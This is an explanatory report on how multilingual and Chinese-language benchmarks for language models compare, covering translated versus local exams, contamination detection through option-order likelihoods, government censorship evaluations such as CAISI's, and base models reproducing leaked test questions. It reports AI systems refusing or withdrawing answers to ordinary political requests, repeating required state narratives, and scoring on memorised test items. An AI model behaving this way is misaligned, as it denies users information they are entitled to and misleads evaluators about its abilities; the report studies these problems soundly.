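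The tests with the lowest and highest shares of culturally sensitive questions fit the idea that local content makes a translated exam less useful. Of Skolprov's 545 questions, 340 are medical and 125 cover mathematics and physics, subjects that MMLU also tests. SwedishFacts is almost entirely about Sweden. The tests in between fit less well. NRK-Quiz has a robust effect even though 85.8% of its questions are culturally sensitive, and the Estonian part of INCLUDE has a marginal effect even though only 16.5% of its questions are. The Estonian part has 224 questions, so its scores are noisy.

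Thellmann and colleagues conclude that what matters is how much a local test's content overlaps with MMLU's, not how few culturally sensitive questions it has. This is plausible, but they didn't measure overlap directly for several of the tests, and it isn't obvious why a Norwegian broadcaster's quiz should overlap much with an American exam.

Unlike the other tests, SwedishFacts also requires models to write an answer instead of choosing one. According to *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge* (Kunz, 2025), two student assistants wrote the questions, most of them about guest hosts of a popular radio program. One asks which brand of bicycle Stig Johansson rides in the Vätternrundan race. Knowing a lot about medicine or American law doesn't help with such a question, and a larger model has only a modest advantage. In Kunz's own tests, EuroLLM 9B, which was trained on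 European languages, found 23.1% of the answers in Swedish, while Google's Gemma 3, three times its size, found 25.0%.

The open-ended format also causes problems. Kunz gave credit when a response contained the expected words, which favors long responses. One Llama model correctly described Sven-Göran Eriksson as a soccer coach, then made mistakes about the teams he had managed, and still got full credit. The weak result for SwedishFacts could therefore reflect its Swedish content, its format, or both. Thellmann and colleagues could not separate the two. Doing so would require a multiple-choice test with similar content or an open-ended test with little local content.

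Some evidence from Estonia suggests that content matters even when the format stays the same. Lillepalu and Alumäe (2025), in *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark*, compiled Exam-ET, which covers school subjects, and took 800 multiple-choice questions from an Estonian trivia board game. Gemma 3 12B scored 73.6% on the exams and 42.6% on the trivia. A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had trained further on Estonian scored 57.5% and 58.6%, which was 16 points lower than Gemma on the exams but 16 points higher on the trivia. This is an extreme case, since one of the two models had been adapted to Estonian. Across all the models tested, exam and trivia scores were strongly correlated.

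### Local exams in more languages

*INCLUDE* is one of the largest attempts to replace translated exams with local ones. Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) collected 197,243 multiple-choice questions in 44 languages from sources in 52 countries, including school and university exams, professional licensing exams and driving tests. About 60% of the questions were newly collected, and native speakers checked that these had been extracted correctly. The rest came from existing collections, including the Chinese exam set CMMLU.

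Local exams can include questions that don't depend on local knowledge. Romanou and colleagues classified 34.4% of the questions as independent of region, such as those in mathematics and physics. They labelled whole exams instead of individual questions, so the figure is approximate. The mix of questions also varies between languages, as the Estonian and Lithuanian rows of the table show.

GPT-4o did better on general history exams than on exams about the region's own history in every language that had both, except Telugu. This suggests that it lacks local knowledge, although the regional exams may also have been harder. INCLUDE's exams also weren't matched for difficulty across languages, so they are better for comparing models than for comparing languages.

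Among leading models, INCLUDE and translated MMLU can give very similar rankings. In February 2026, Alibaba Cloud published scores for its Qwen3.5 and five other models. The six models ranked in the same order on OpenAI's translated MMLU and on INCLUDE, except that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 swapped places. The gaps between models changed more, with Qwen3.5 trailing Gemini 3 Pro by 2.1 points on the translated exam and 4.9 on INCLUDE.

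Averages over many languages can hide larger changes in individual languages. For *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025), annotators in 31 languages wrote questions based on Wikipedia passages about locally relevant topics, and translators put the English questions into the other 30. Switching between local and translated questions changed some models' scores in a single language by more than 20 points, but the overall ranking of the 11 models, based on their average scores across languages, stayed the same. Gains and losses largely cancel in those averages. GPT-4o's differences ranged from −22 to +14 points but averaged only 0.35. Hupkes and Bogoychev reasonably conclude that translated questions may be adequate for comparing models on average, but not for estimating how good a model is in one language.

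### Do local exams agree with users?

If the aim is to find the model that people in a country would prefer, a local exam is also only an indirect measure. The best-known evidence comes from the survey that Lin and colleagues cite, *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It compared the benchmark rankings of 30 models with votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two anonymous answers. Native benchmarks agreed more closely with the votes, but this result rests on comparing a single native exam, CMMLU, with two Chinese translations of MMLU.

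Two other translated tests in Chinese correlated more strongly with the votes than CMMLU, which had a correlation of 0.68. The correlation was 0.82 for the science exam ARC and 0.86 for the arithmetic problems in MGSM. The subject of a test can therefore matter more than whether it was translated. Wu and colleagues also did not control for general model strength.

Lillepalu and Alumäe found a stronger relationship in Estonian. Volunteers compared anonymous answers from 12 models, and the models' win rates had a correlation of 0.86 with their Exam-ET scores. The correlation was much weaker for some other native tests, at 0.48 for grammar correction and 0.44 for news summaries. Even so, the volunteers preferred Gemma 2 27B's answers more often than GPT-4o's, although Gemma scored 76.0% on the exams and GPT-4o scored 90.0%. Of the 57 questions used for these votes, 47 were translated from an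 English test, so the votes are weak evidence about specifically Estonian needs.

Native exams were much worse at predicting user ratings in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026). The researchers compared INCLUDE scores with user ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) for Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a large Qwen3 model, each with and without extended reasoning. The correlation was −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with only six data points. INCLUDE scores had a correlation of 0.83 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder English exam in the style of MMLU. The researchers also found that most of one Qwen3 model's mistakes on INCLUDE came from missing facts, and few from misunderstanding the question.

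Differences in model strength probably explain part of the contrast with Estonia. The Estonian comparison ranged from models with 8 or 9 billion parameters to leading commercial systems, so almost any reasonable test would have agreed somewhat with the volunteers, whereas Skorobogat and colleagues deliberately chose models of similar strength. Extended reasoning also raised exam scores sharply, but often did not make users like the answers more.

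Multiple-choice exams, whether translated or local, also reveal little about how well a model writes. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) reports that models trained on machine-translated text scored much higher on standard multilingual benchmarks than models trained on native text. But in blind comparisons of fluency, people more often preferred the native-text models in Swedish, Danish, Finnish, Dutch and Spanish. Norwegian Bokmål was the exception among the six languages with at least 20 judgments. The evidence is limited, with 243 judgments for Swedish and only 20 for Spanish.

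## Chinese-language exams and the evidence that their questions leaked

Chinese exams are the native exams that matter most for comparing Chinese and American models. Chinese models often do better on them than their results in English suggest. The reason may be more knowledge of China, better Chinese, or training data that included the questions.

### What the tests contain

In 2023, Huang, Bai and colleagues released C-Eval, a set of 13,948 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects, from middle school to professional licensing. The team came mainly from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tsinghua University and universities in Edinburgh and Hong Kong. *C-EVAL* argues that even flawless translations of English exams would be the wrong test for models meant for China, because users there care about Chinese law, history and culture.

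The researchers also tried to avoid questions that models had already seen. They took most questions from mock exams and small local exams, usually in PDF or Word files, because official national exams circulate widely online. Some college questions came from past university exams that students had shared, and about 2,000 came from a website that doesn't make them freely available. The researchers published the 12,342 questions in the test set without the answers. Developers send their models' answers to a website, which returns a score.

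Huang and colleagues did not label individual questions as culturally sensitive. Judging by subject titles alone, about 20 of the 52 depend heavily on Chinese law, politics, history or literature. They include Mao Zedong Thought, modern Chinese history, and the exams for lawyers and civil servants. Another 20 are in science, technology and mathematics. Many questions outside these technical subjects would also make sense in any country, such as an economics question about what a more sharply curved Lorenz curve implies about income inequality.

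CMMLU, a similar benchmark that Haonan Li, Yixuan Zhang and colleagues released in the same year, has 11,528 exam questions. Some cover subjects, such as Chinese driving rules, where the answers apply only in China.

*Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses short factual questions without answer options. The Alibaba researchers had a language model write 10,000 questions and answers from Wikipedia and similar texts. They discarded questions that four strong models (two Chinese, two American) all answered correctly, then removed others that failed automatic checks. Two people independently looked up the answer to each remaining question, and a third settled disagreements. About 3,000 questions remained, of which only 323 are about Chinese culture.

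### Where Chinese models had an advantage

American models led C-Eval when it came out. GPT-4 scored 66.4%, ChatGPT 51.0% and Anthropic's Claude 50.5%, while GLM-130B, the best model from a Chinese institution, scored 44.0%. GLM-130B trailed ChatGPT by 12.3 points in science, technology and mathematics, but by only 2.2 in social science and 1.1 in the humanities. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps to GLM-130B's larger share of Chinese training data. That may be right, but weakness at mathematics could also produce this pattern.

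Skill in Chinese affected some early models' scores. Meta's LLaMA-65B was the best open-weight model on the English MMLU, but it scored 34.7% on C-Eval, below the 38.9% of ChatGLM-6B, a Chinese model less than a tenth of its size. The ranking reversed when the prompt included five solved examples, with LLaMA-65B scoring 38.8% and ChatGLM-6B 34.5%.

Chinese SimpleQA gives a clearer view of local knowledge because it reports scores by topic. The table shows F-scores for two American and two Chinese models from 2024. An F-score combines the share of all questions a model answered correctly with the share of attempted questions it answered correctly.

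| Topic | Questions | o1-preview (US) | Doubao-pro-32k (China) | GPT-4o (US) | GLM-4-Plus (China) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chinese culture | 323 | 45.7 | 61.8 | 39.4 | 56.5 |
| Humanities | 623 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Engineering and technology | 473 | 72.4 | 69.0 | 65.1 | 64.9 |
| Life, art and culture | 602 | 65.0 | 56.1 | 53.3 | 50.7 |
| Society | 450 | 73.5 | 64.2 | 68.6 | 66.6 |
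| Natural science | 529 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 62.0 | 62.8 |
| All topics | 3,000 | 67.9 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 60.9 |

GLM-4-Plus beat GPT-4o by 1.2 points overall, but GPT-4o would have been slightly ahead without the questions about Chinese culture. Those questions make up 11% of the test, and GLM-4-Plus led on them by 17.1 points, which adds about 1.8 points to its overall advantage.

Local knowledge explains less of the change in rankings between the English and Chinese tests. Doubao-pro-32k, from ByteDance, ranked 12th on the English SimpleQA and second on the Chinese one, and it would still have been second without the culture questions. The other topics may also include facts that Chinese texts cover better, or Doubao may recall facts better when asked in Chinese. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask the same questions in both languages.

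Another experiment suggests that scores on this test depend mostly on which facts a model has stored. When He et al. gave models search results along with the questions, the gap between GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model, fell from 42.4 points to 9.3. The small model could evidently understand the questions and use the answers in the search results.

In DeepSeek's 2026 results, V4-Pro-Max came much closer to its best rival on the Chinese questions than on the English ones. This is consistent with Chinese models still having an advantage on Chinese facts, but the results don't include a breakdown by topic, so we can't tell how much of that advantage comes from culture.

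### Recent rankings in Chinese

C-Eval no longer separates strong models well. The best score on LLM Reference's *C-Eval* page, which tracked 19 models in November 2026, was 92.8%. DeepSeek reported that score for R1-Zero, a model from early 2025. At this level, most of the remaining differences between models come from a small number of hard or faulty questions.

The contents of SuperCLUE, a ranking by the Chinese evaluation group CLUE, have changed over time. *SuperCLUE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the original version, which combined 9,900 user votes, 600 open-ended questions and a set of multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 judged the open-ended answers by comparing them with ChatGPT's. It rated its own answers as wins or ties 94.6% of the time, compared with 57.9% for MiniMax, the best Chinese model. GPT-4 may have favored its own answers, but it also beat MiniMax by ten points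 on the multiple-choice questions, which need no judge.

By July 2026, SuperCLUE had become mainly a test of general skills in Chinese, and none of its six parts was an exam about China. According to *中文大模型谁最强？* (2026), a report on that month's ranking by the Chinese technology site 快科技, coding tasks for agents counted for 25% of the score and mathematical reasoning for 18%. Scientific reasoning, following precise instructions and avoiding made-up facts counted for 16% each, and planning tasks for 9%.

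Google's Gemini 4 Argon, an American model, led the November edition with 73.62, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 61.46, according to TechWeb's *最新中文大模型排名出炉！Kimi拿下国内第一，Gemini登顶总榜* (2026). Two weeks later, 快科技's *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第一，中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026) reported that two new Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max (61.61) and Tencent's Hy4 (61.01), had tied with Kimi. SuperCLUE treats differences of less than a point as ties.

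That tie rule is sensible because some parts of the test seem very small. The coding scores and timeout rates in the second report are all multiples of 1/26, which suggests that the coding part had only 26 tasks. If it still counted for a quarter of the total, each task was worth almost a full point. Gemini's 12-point lead is much too large to come from one or two lucky tasks.

The gap had looked much smaller in March, but scores from different editions are not comparable. *2026国产AI多极引领，海外仅剩三短板* (天天值得买, 2026), a repost on the Chinese portal Sina, put ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro at 71.53, less than a point behind GPT-5.4 in third place. Qwen3.8-Max scored 71.48 in July, and a September version of the same model scored about 43 in the November edition. That version ran out of time on 69% of the coding questions, so the time limit may also have lowered its score.

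Two Chinese-language tests that the University of Hong Kong's business school ran in 2025 produced different winners. *Evaluation of Olympiad Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues) found American models in the top six places, with GPT-5 scoring 48 and the best Chinese models 28. The same team's ranking of text-based reasoning, *大语言模型推理能力榜* (蒋, 鲁 and colleagues), put Doubao 1.5 Pro first and GPT-5 second. GPT-5 ran in its extended reasoning mode on the olympiad problems and in automatic mode on the other test, which may have contributed to the difference. Still, a Chinese-language test evidently doesn't guarantee that a Chinese model will win.

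### How the option-order test detects leaks

The multiple-choice format makes it possible to check whether a model has seen a question before. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (Ni, Kong and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Chinese institutions, relies on the fact that the order of the options doesn't affect a question's meaning. For example, an MMLU question asks which of these is not connective tissue: ligaments, muscle, blood or cartilage. A model that has memorized the question may assign this order a much higher probability than any other, which a model that has never seen it would have little reason to do.

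The test first generates every possible order of the options. Four options give 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 versions of the question. The model then calculates how likely each version is as a piece of text:

ℓ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>t</sub> log P(w<sub>t</sub> | w<sub>1</sub>, …, w<sub>t−1</sub>)

Here w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>2</sub>, … are the tokens of the question and its options in order i, and P is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the earlier ones. The model doesn't have to answer the question. If the original order has the highest ℓ of the 24 orders, the test flags the question as leaked. If all orders were equally natural, this would happen by chance for one question in 24, or 4.2%.

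This method fails if the training data contained the question with its options in a different order, because the model would then favor that order. Ni and colleagues therefore added a second method for shuffled copies. It flags a question if the most likely order, whichever that is, stands out sharply from the others, as measured by an algorithm called an isolation forest.

To test the first method, the researchers took 1,000 questions from MMLU and trained Meta's LLaMA2-7B on half of them. They did the same with CMMLU and Qwen2-7B, then checked which questions the method flagged. The table shows the results after one, five and ten passes through the training questions. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the precision and recall that Ni and colleagues report.

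| Passes | MMLU: leaks found | MMLU: false alarms | CMMLU: leaks found | CMMLU: false alarms |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 62% | 20% | 26% | 6% |
| 5 | 95% | 18% | 98% | 5% |
| 10 | 97% | 15% | 100% | 5% |

The method works well when a model has seen a question many times, but it can miss most questions the model has seen only once. The second method is weaker. After one training pass, it was right about half the time, which is no better than chance. After ten passes, it was right for 80% of the MMLU questions and 85% of the CMMLU questions. Even then, it wrongly flagged more than a fifth of the questions the researchers had left out of training.

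The false alarm rate on MMLU is several times the 4.2% expected by chance. Some of those questions may have been in LLaMA2-7B's original training data, in which case those alarms were correct. The original order may also often be the most natural one, for example when the options are numbers in ascending order or the last one is "all of the above". Either way, the share of flagged questions is not a direct estimate of how much of MMLU leaked.

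### Results by model family

Ni and colleagues ran both methods on 35 open-weight models, using MMLU, C-Eval, CMMLU and a Chinese medical exam called CMB, and ranked the models by the second method. The results cover only models from 2024 and earlier. Researchers have used other evidence to look for leaks in models released in 2026.

Alibaba's Qwen models showed the highest risk of leaked questions overall. The five highest-risk models on C-Eval were all Qwen models, led by Qwen1.5-110B and Qwen2-72B, as were the top two on MMLU. Larger models tended to have more flagged questions, perhaps because they memorize more of their training data.

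The strongest evidence comes from the medical exam, CMB. Its questions have five options, which can appear in 120 orders, so a model should prefer the original order by chance less than 1% of the time. Qwen2-72B preferred it 42% of the time, and the Qwen models' rates were almost ten times those of other models. A natural order among the options is unlikely to explain this alone, since it should have affected the other model families too.

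The evidence that CMMLU leaked is much weaker. The first method flagged only about 4% of its questions, which is what chance would produce. Qwen models stood out only on the second method. Ni and colleagues suggest that either CMMLU's builders or the model developers shuffled the options, which would keep the first method from detecting a leak. However, the researchers had used Qwen2-7B in their trial as a model that supposedly hadn't seen the CMMLU questions. If the Qwen models had seen them, some of the apparent false alarms in that trial were real leaks, and the method is more accurate than the trial indicated.

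Not all Chinese developers' models had a high risk. GLM4-9B and MiniCPM3-4B, both Chinese, had the lowest risk on MMLU, C-Eval and CMMLU and low risk on CMB. The Yi, DeepSeek and Baichuan families showed slight signs of leakage, although Yi models also took three of the top five places on MMLU.

Ni and colleagues also describe leakage of the English MMLU as a serious concern, and report that it differs fairly little between models. The high rate of false alarms in their trial makes the size of that leak uncertain, but there is no good reason to treat MMLU as clean and the Chinese exams as compromised.

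### Could leaks explain the Chinese lead?

A flagged question does not show that a developer cheated. C-Eval's mock exams were online before the benchmark existed, so a company that collects Chinese web pages in bulk could easily pick them up by accident. The test also can't detect a leaked question that someone has reworded or translated, and it doesn't work on Chinese SimpleQA, which has no answer options.

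The test also doesn't show that a leak raised a model's score, because it checks only whether the model recognizes the question and options, not the answer. Anyone can download C-Eval's test questions but not the official answers, so a model might recognize thousands of questions and still have to work out the answers. However, the original exam files may have included answers, and a model could have learned them there.

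C-Eval publishes the answers to a separate set of 1,346 validation questions, so a model that has trained on those answers should score higher on that set than on the test set. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 66.7% on the validation questions and 66.4% on the test, and GLM-130B scored 44.2% and 44.0%. The largest difference among the 11 models was 3.9 points, for LLaMA-65B. A much larger gap in a later model would suggest that it had trained on the published answers. Comparing the two scores would not reveal whether a model had learned from the original exam files, because both sets come from the same kinds of sources.

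Chinese models keep some of their advantage on questions that can't have leaked in this way. Chinese SimpleQA (He et al., 2024) tested models that were already available on newly written questions. GLM4-9B, one of the two models with the lowest leak risk, scored 28.8 on Chinese culture, compared with 8.5 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It also led by 7 to 12 points on each of the other five topics. At this size, the Chinese model seems to have known more about China and also more about other subjects when asked in Chinese. The larger models in the earlier table differed much less outside Chinese culture.

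Leaks are harder to rule out for exam results, such as the 6.9-point lead over GPT-4o that Lin and colleagues found for Qwen Max on INCLUDE's Chinese exams. Some of INCLUDE's questions come from CMMLU, where the Qwen family had the highest risk on the weaker leak test, so part of that lead could come from familiar questions. The option-order test is hard to run on closed models such as Qwen Max and GPT-4o because it needs the probability of every token in the question, which their developers don't normally provide. For the same reason, the study of 35 open-weight models doesn't show whether the leading American models had also seen the Chinese exams.

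## Questions whose accepted answer depends on the country

Chinese and American examiners would accept the same answers to most exam questions, but not to some political ones. C-Eval and CMMLU, the Chinese exams on which DeepSeek and Alibaba report scores in the 80s and 90s, include questions about China's political system. According to the China Media Project (2025), a research group that follows Chinese media, these exams reflect a consensus about what a model must know to discuss that system correctly in Chinese. Some of the same answers could count as failures on a US government test.

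### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

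NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* uses politically sensitive questions and a list of Chinese Communist Party talking points that answers might repeat. The score is the average percentage of talking points that a model agrees with when asked a question, so lower is better. CAISI checks answers against claims it considers misleading, whereas an ordinary exam checks them against a correct answer. Taken literally, this definition gives a perfect score of 0% to any response that repeats no talking points, including a refusal or an answer that is false in some other way.

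Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that DeepSeek V3.1 scored 5% when CAISI asked the questions in English and 12% when it asked them in Chinese, while the American models scored 2 to 3% in both languages. CAISI ran the models' weights itself, so the scores don't reflect any filters that DeepSeek adds to its own app.

In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in four languages. Kimi agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Its score in Chinese was similar to that of DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had added questions and talking points since September, so Kimi's 26% isn't comparable with V3.1's 12%.

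CAISI seems to have stopped publishing such results. NIST's May 2026 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* covers only capability and cost. In an August letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the CCP, cited press reports that CAISI had stopped and asked whether it would test future models.

### What a test in one language misses

Kimi K2 Thinking would have looked nearly uncensored if tested only in English, and heavily censored everywhere if tested only in Chinese. Each score describes what users of one language would get.

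The language of the questions can also change which model looks best. For *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a researcher at the Slovak institute CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories, first in English and then in Mandarin. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia but soon moved on to the leadership of the Communist Party. For the ten most sensitive topics, the table shows how often material about China largely or completely replaced material about the country in question.

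| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---:|---:|
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |

GLM-5 did best in English, but in Mandarin it did far worse than Qwen 3.5. The exact figures are uncertain because the researcher asked each question once, used automatic translation for the Mandarin version and had Claude, an American model, score the answers. The questions also went through OpenRouter, which passes them to various providers, some of which may add their own instructions. Still, these weaknesses are unlikely to explain a rise from 8% to 62%.

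Testing in English and Chinese can miss problems in other languages. StopFake describes an audit of seven questions about the war in Ukraine, in which DeepSeek was largely accurate in English and Ukrainian but endorsed Kremlin talking points in several Russian answers. Answers can also differ between scripts of the same language. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) found that models gave more opinionated answers in Traditional Chinese, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, than in the Simplified Chinese used on the mainland.

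Other researchers have found much smaller differences between languages. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes more than 100 prompts to three Chinese chatbots, whose English, French and Japanese answers were almost identical to their Mandarin ones. One possible reason is that a chatbot service can filter its model's output in any language, whereas CAISI tested DeepSeek's models without such a service.

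### Ignorance, refusal and required answers

A model can score badly on a political question because it lacks the information to answer, because it has the information but doesn't answer, or because it gives an answer that one government requires and another rejects.

A model's lack of knowledge can look like a refusal to answer. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked models to describe political figures. They misspelled the name of one, Mussolini's mistress Clara Petacci, as "Clara Petei". The French model Mistral replied that it relied only on data up to 2023, and the program that sorted the answers counted this as a refusal, although Mistral had probably failed to recognize the name.

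A response from DeepSeek shows more clearly that a system can withhold an answer it is able to give. When the German broadcaster DW asked in English about Taiwan's status, DeepSeek wrote a 662-word analysis, which said that Taiwan operates as an independent state but lacks wide recognition. Seconds later, DeepSeek deleted the analysis and suggested talking about something else. The model could evidently answer the question, so this was a refusal by the service. If DW had seen only the final message, it could not have distinguished the refusal from a lack of knowledge.

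Qwen gave a required answer when CEIAS asked about the "national cuisine" of Taiwan. It first stated that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China, then presented Taiwanese food as part of Chinese cuisine. The answer rejected the premise that Taiwan is a nation, so Qwen had no need to refuse the question, and nothing suggests that it lacked information about the food. CEIAS cites the answer as an example of censorship, but a Chinese regulator could object to an answer that accepted the premise.

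It can be hard to tell whether a false answer is a sign of censorship. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Pan and Xu treat such false answers as a sign of censorship. Noels and colleagues don't count them as refusals, because a company is unlikely to train its model to make things up. Both views could be partly right, since decades of censorship have removed material from the Chinese web, and a model trained on what remains may not know who Liu was.

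A model's ranking depends on which failures a test counts. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%, while no American model refused more than 3% of the time. But only about 8% of BaiChuan's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with about 22% of DeepSeek's and 6 to 10% for the American models. BaiChuan ranked worst among the Chinese models on refusals but tied for best on accuracy, partly because a model that refuses more often has fewer chances to be wrong.

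Every model that Pan and Xu tested in both languages refused more often in Chinese than in English, but refusal rates differed more between Chinese and American models than between the two languages.

### What Chinese rules require

China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI require models to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launching them.

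The accompanying technical standards turn these principles into a benchmark. According to CEIAS, a company must submit 2,000 test questions covering political content and other risks, such as discrimination and intellectual-property violations. The model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them, either by refusing or by staying within approved limits. It may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords.

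These limits give developers a reason to train models to recite the official position. A model that refused every question with a political keyword would risk exceeding the 5% limit, while one that recited the official position could meet both requirements. An answer that helps a model pass the Chinese assessment could therefore raise its CAISI score.

Pan and Xu found some evidence that the rules shape the models' behavior. The difference between Chinese and American models' refusal rates was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology or a general tendency to refuse can't explain all of the difference on sensitive topics. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, was the only one released before the Measures took effect. But one early model is weak evidence, and Pan and Xu caution that their comparison doesn't establish cause.

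### Who should write the answer key

One view is that many of these questions have factual answers, even where a government requires a false one. Pan and Xu's answer key requires a description of Gao Yu to state that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. People can accept that without agreeing with American foreign policy. The same holds for the existence of detention camps for Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in western China. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that one DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of the camps. A model that developers had derived from it answered that the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

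Other questions are less clear-cut. The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, a Reuters report from July 2025, describes tests in which State and Commerce Department officials put lists of questions to Chinese models in Chinese and English. They recorded whether a model engaged with each question and, if it did, how closely it followed Beijing's talking points, for example by backing China's claims to disputed islands in the South China Sea. Backing those claims takes a side in a territorial dispute, which is a different fault from denying that an arrest took place, but a single percentage combines both faults.

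The main objection to a government testing its rival's models is that the government chooses the topics. In its AI Action Plan, the White House told CAISI to test Chinese models for CCP talking points and censorship. CAISI ran the same questions on American models, but testing for CCP talking points can't reveal false claims that favor the United States. The officials involved also had political aims. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said CAISI's report showed that "American AI dominates", and a State Department official told Reuters that the department might publish its own results to warn about Chinese models.

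This objection doesn't make CAISI's individual findings wrong. The test can support the claim that DeepSeek's models repeat CCP narratives more often than American models do, particularly in Chinese. But because it covers only one government's narratives, it can't show that American models are more truthful about politics in general.

To try to avoid relying on any government's answer key, Noels and colleagues used agreement among models as their standard. They counted a crime or achievement as omitted from a model's description of a person if at least 80% of the models mentioned it. But most of the models were Western, which the researchers say may exaggerate omissions by the others. The models also reached that level of agreement about crimes for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China.

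Another method is to change only the country in a request and compare the responses. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) does this in English, then repeats the experiment in Chinese for the models developed in China. The method requires no answer key, but it can reveal only inconsistency, so a model that praised every government equally would pass.

### Similar tests of American models

Some American models are also more likely to refuse requests to criticize certain governments. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tested ten models, most of them American, with identical requests for political material about different countries. The board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, ran the tests from Australia. On average, the models refused 34% of requests to criticize authorities in five countries with restrictive speech laws, including China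 and Saudi Arabia, compared with 14% for five freer countries, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but fulfilled all five about Donald Trump, though five requests per leader is a small sample. Refusals varied widely between models, and Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests.

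Noels and colleagues found a different pattern when they asked models to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often when asked about people born in China. With its default safety filters, Google's Gemini refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. Baidu's model rarely refused to describe Chinese figures but often left out details that other models mentioned, so counting refusals alone would have made it look open.

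American models also answer differently depending on the language of the prompt. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English and compared each pair of answers. For GPT-3.5, nine research assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favorable to China's government 75% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt about half the time, as they would by chance. When a language model judged the answers about China, it chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. These figures show how often one answer was more favorable, not by how much, so they are compatible with the low American scores on CAISI's test.

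Waight and colleagues attribute the difference largely to training data. They found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a large public collection overlapped heavily with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They then trained Meta's Llama 2 13B on 6,400 scripted articles. Almost 80% of the time, the retrained model's answers in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's. Training on other state-controlled articles on similar topics from the same dates had a weaker effect. Models from American developers can therefore pick up some of Beijing's framing even though the developers aren't subject to Chinese rules, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of this material is in their training data.

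Most of the commercial models in that study date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of its authors, has since repeated the test of whether models can complete distinctive phrases from Chinese state media, and newer models completed them much more often. A model can complete a phrase without endorsing its message, so this result alone doesn't show that newer models give answers more favorable to Beijing.

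## Test questions found in models released in 2026

The option-order test showed that some Chinese models from 2024 and earlier recognized exam questions, but not whether they had learned the answers. In November 2026, Qin, Xie and colleagues at the company Xinxu AI and the Shanghai-based research group GAIR published much stronger evidence about newer models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. They tested four open-weight base models from Chinese companies on 20 English-language benchmarks. Some of the models wrote out whole test questions and the correct answers without having been shown them.

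### Letting a base model write on

A base model only continues text, so researchers usually test one by showing it a few solved questions followed by an unsolved one for it to answer. Unless stopped, the model then writes more questions and answers in the same format. Evaluation software normally cuts the text off after the first answer. Qin and colleagues instead let the model continue to a length limit, then searched the extra text for questions from the same benchmark's test set.

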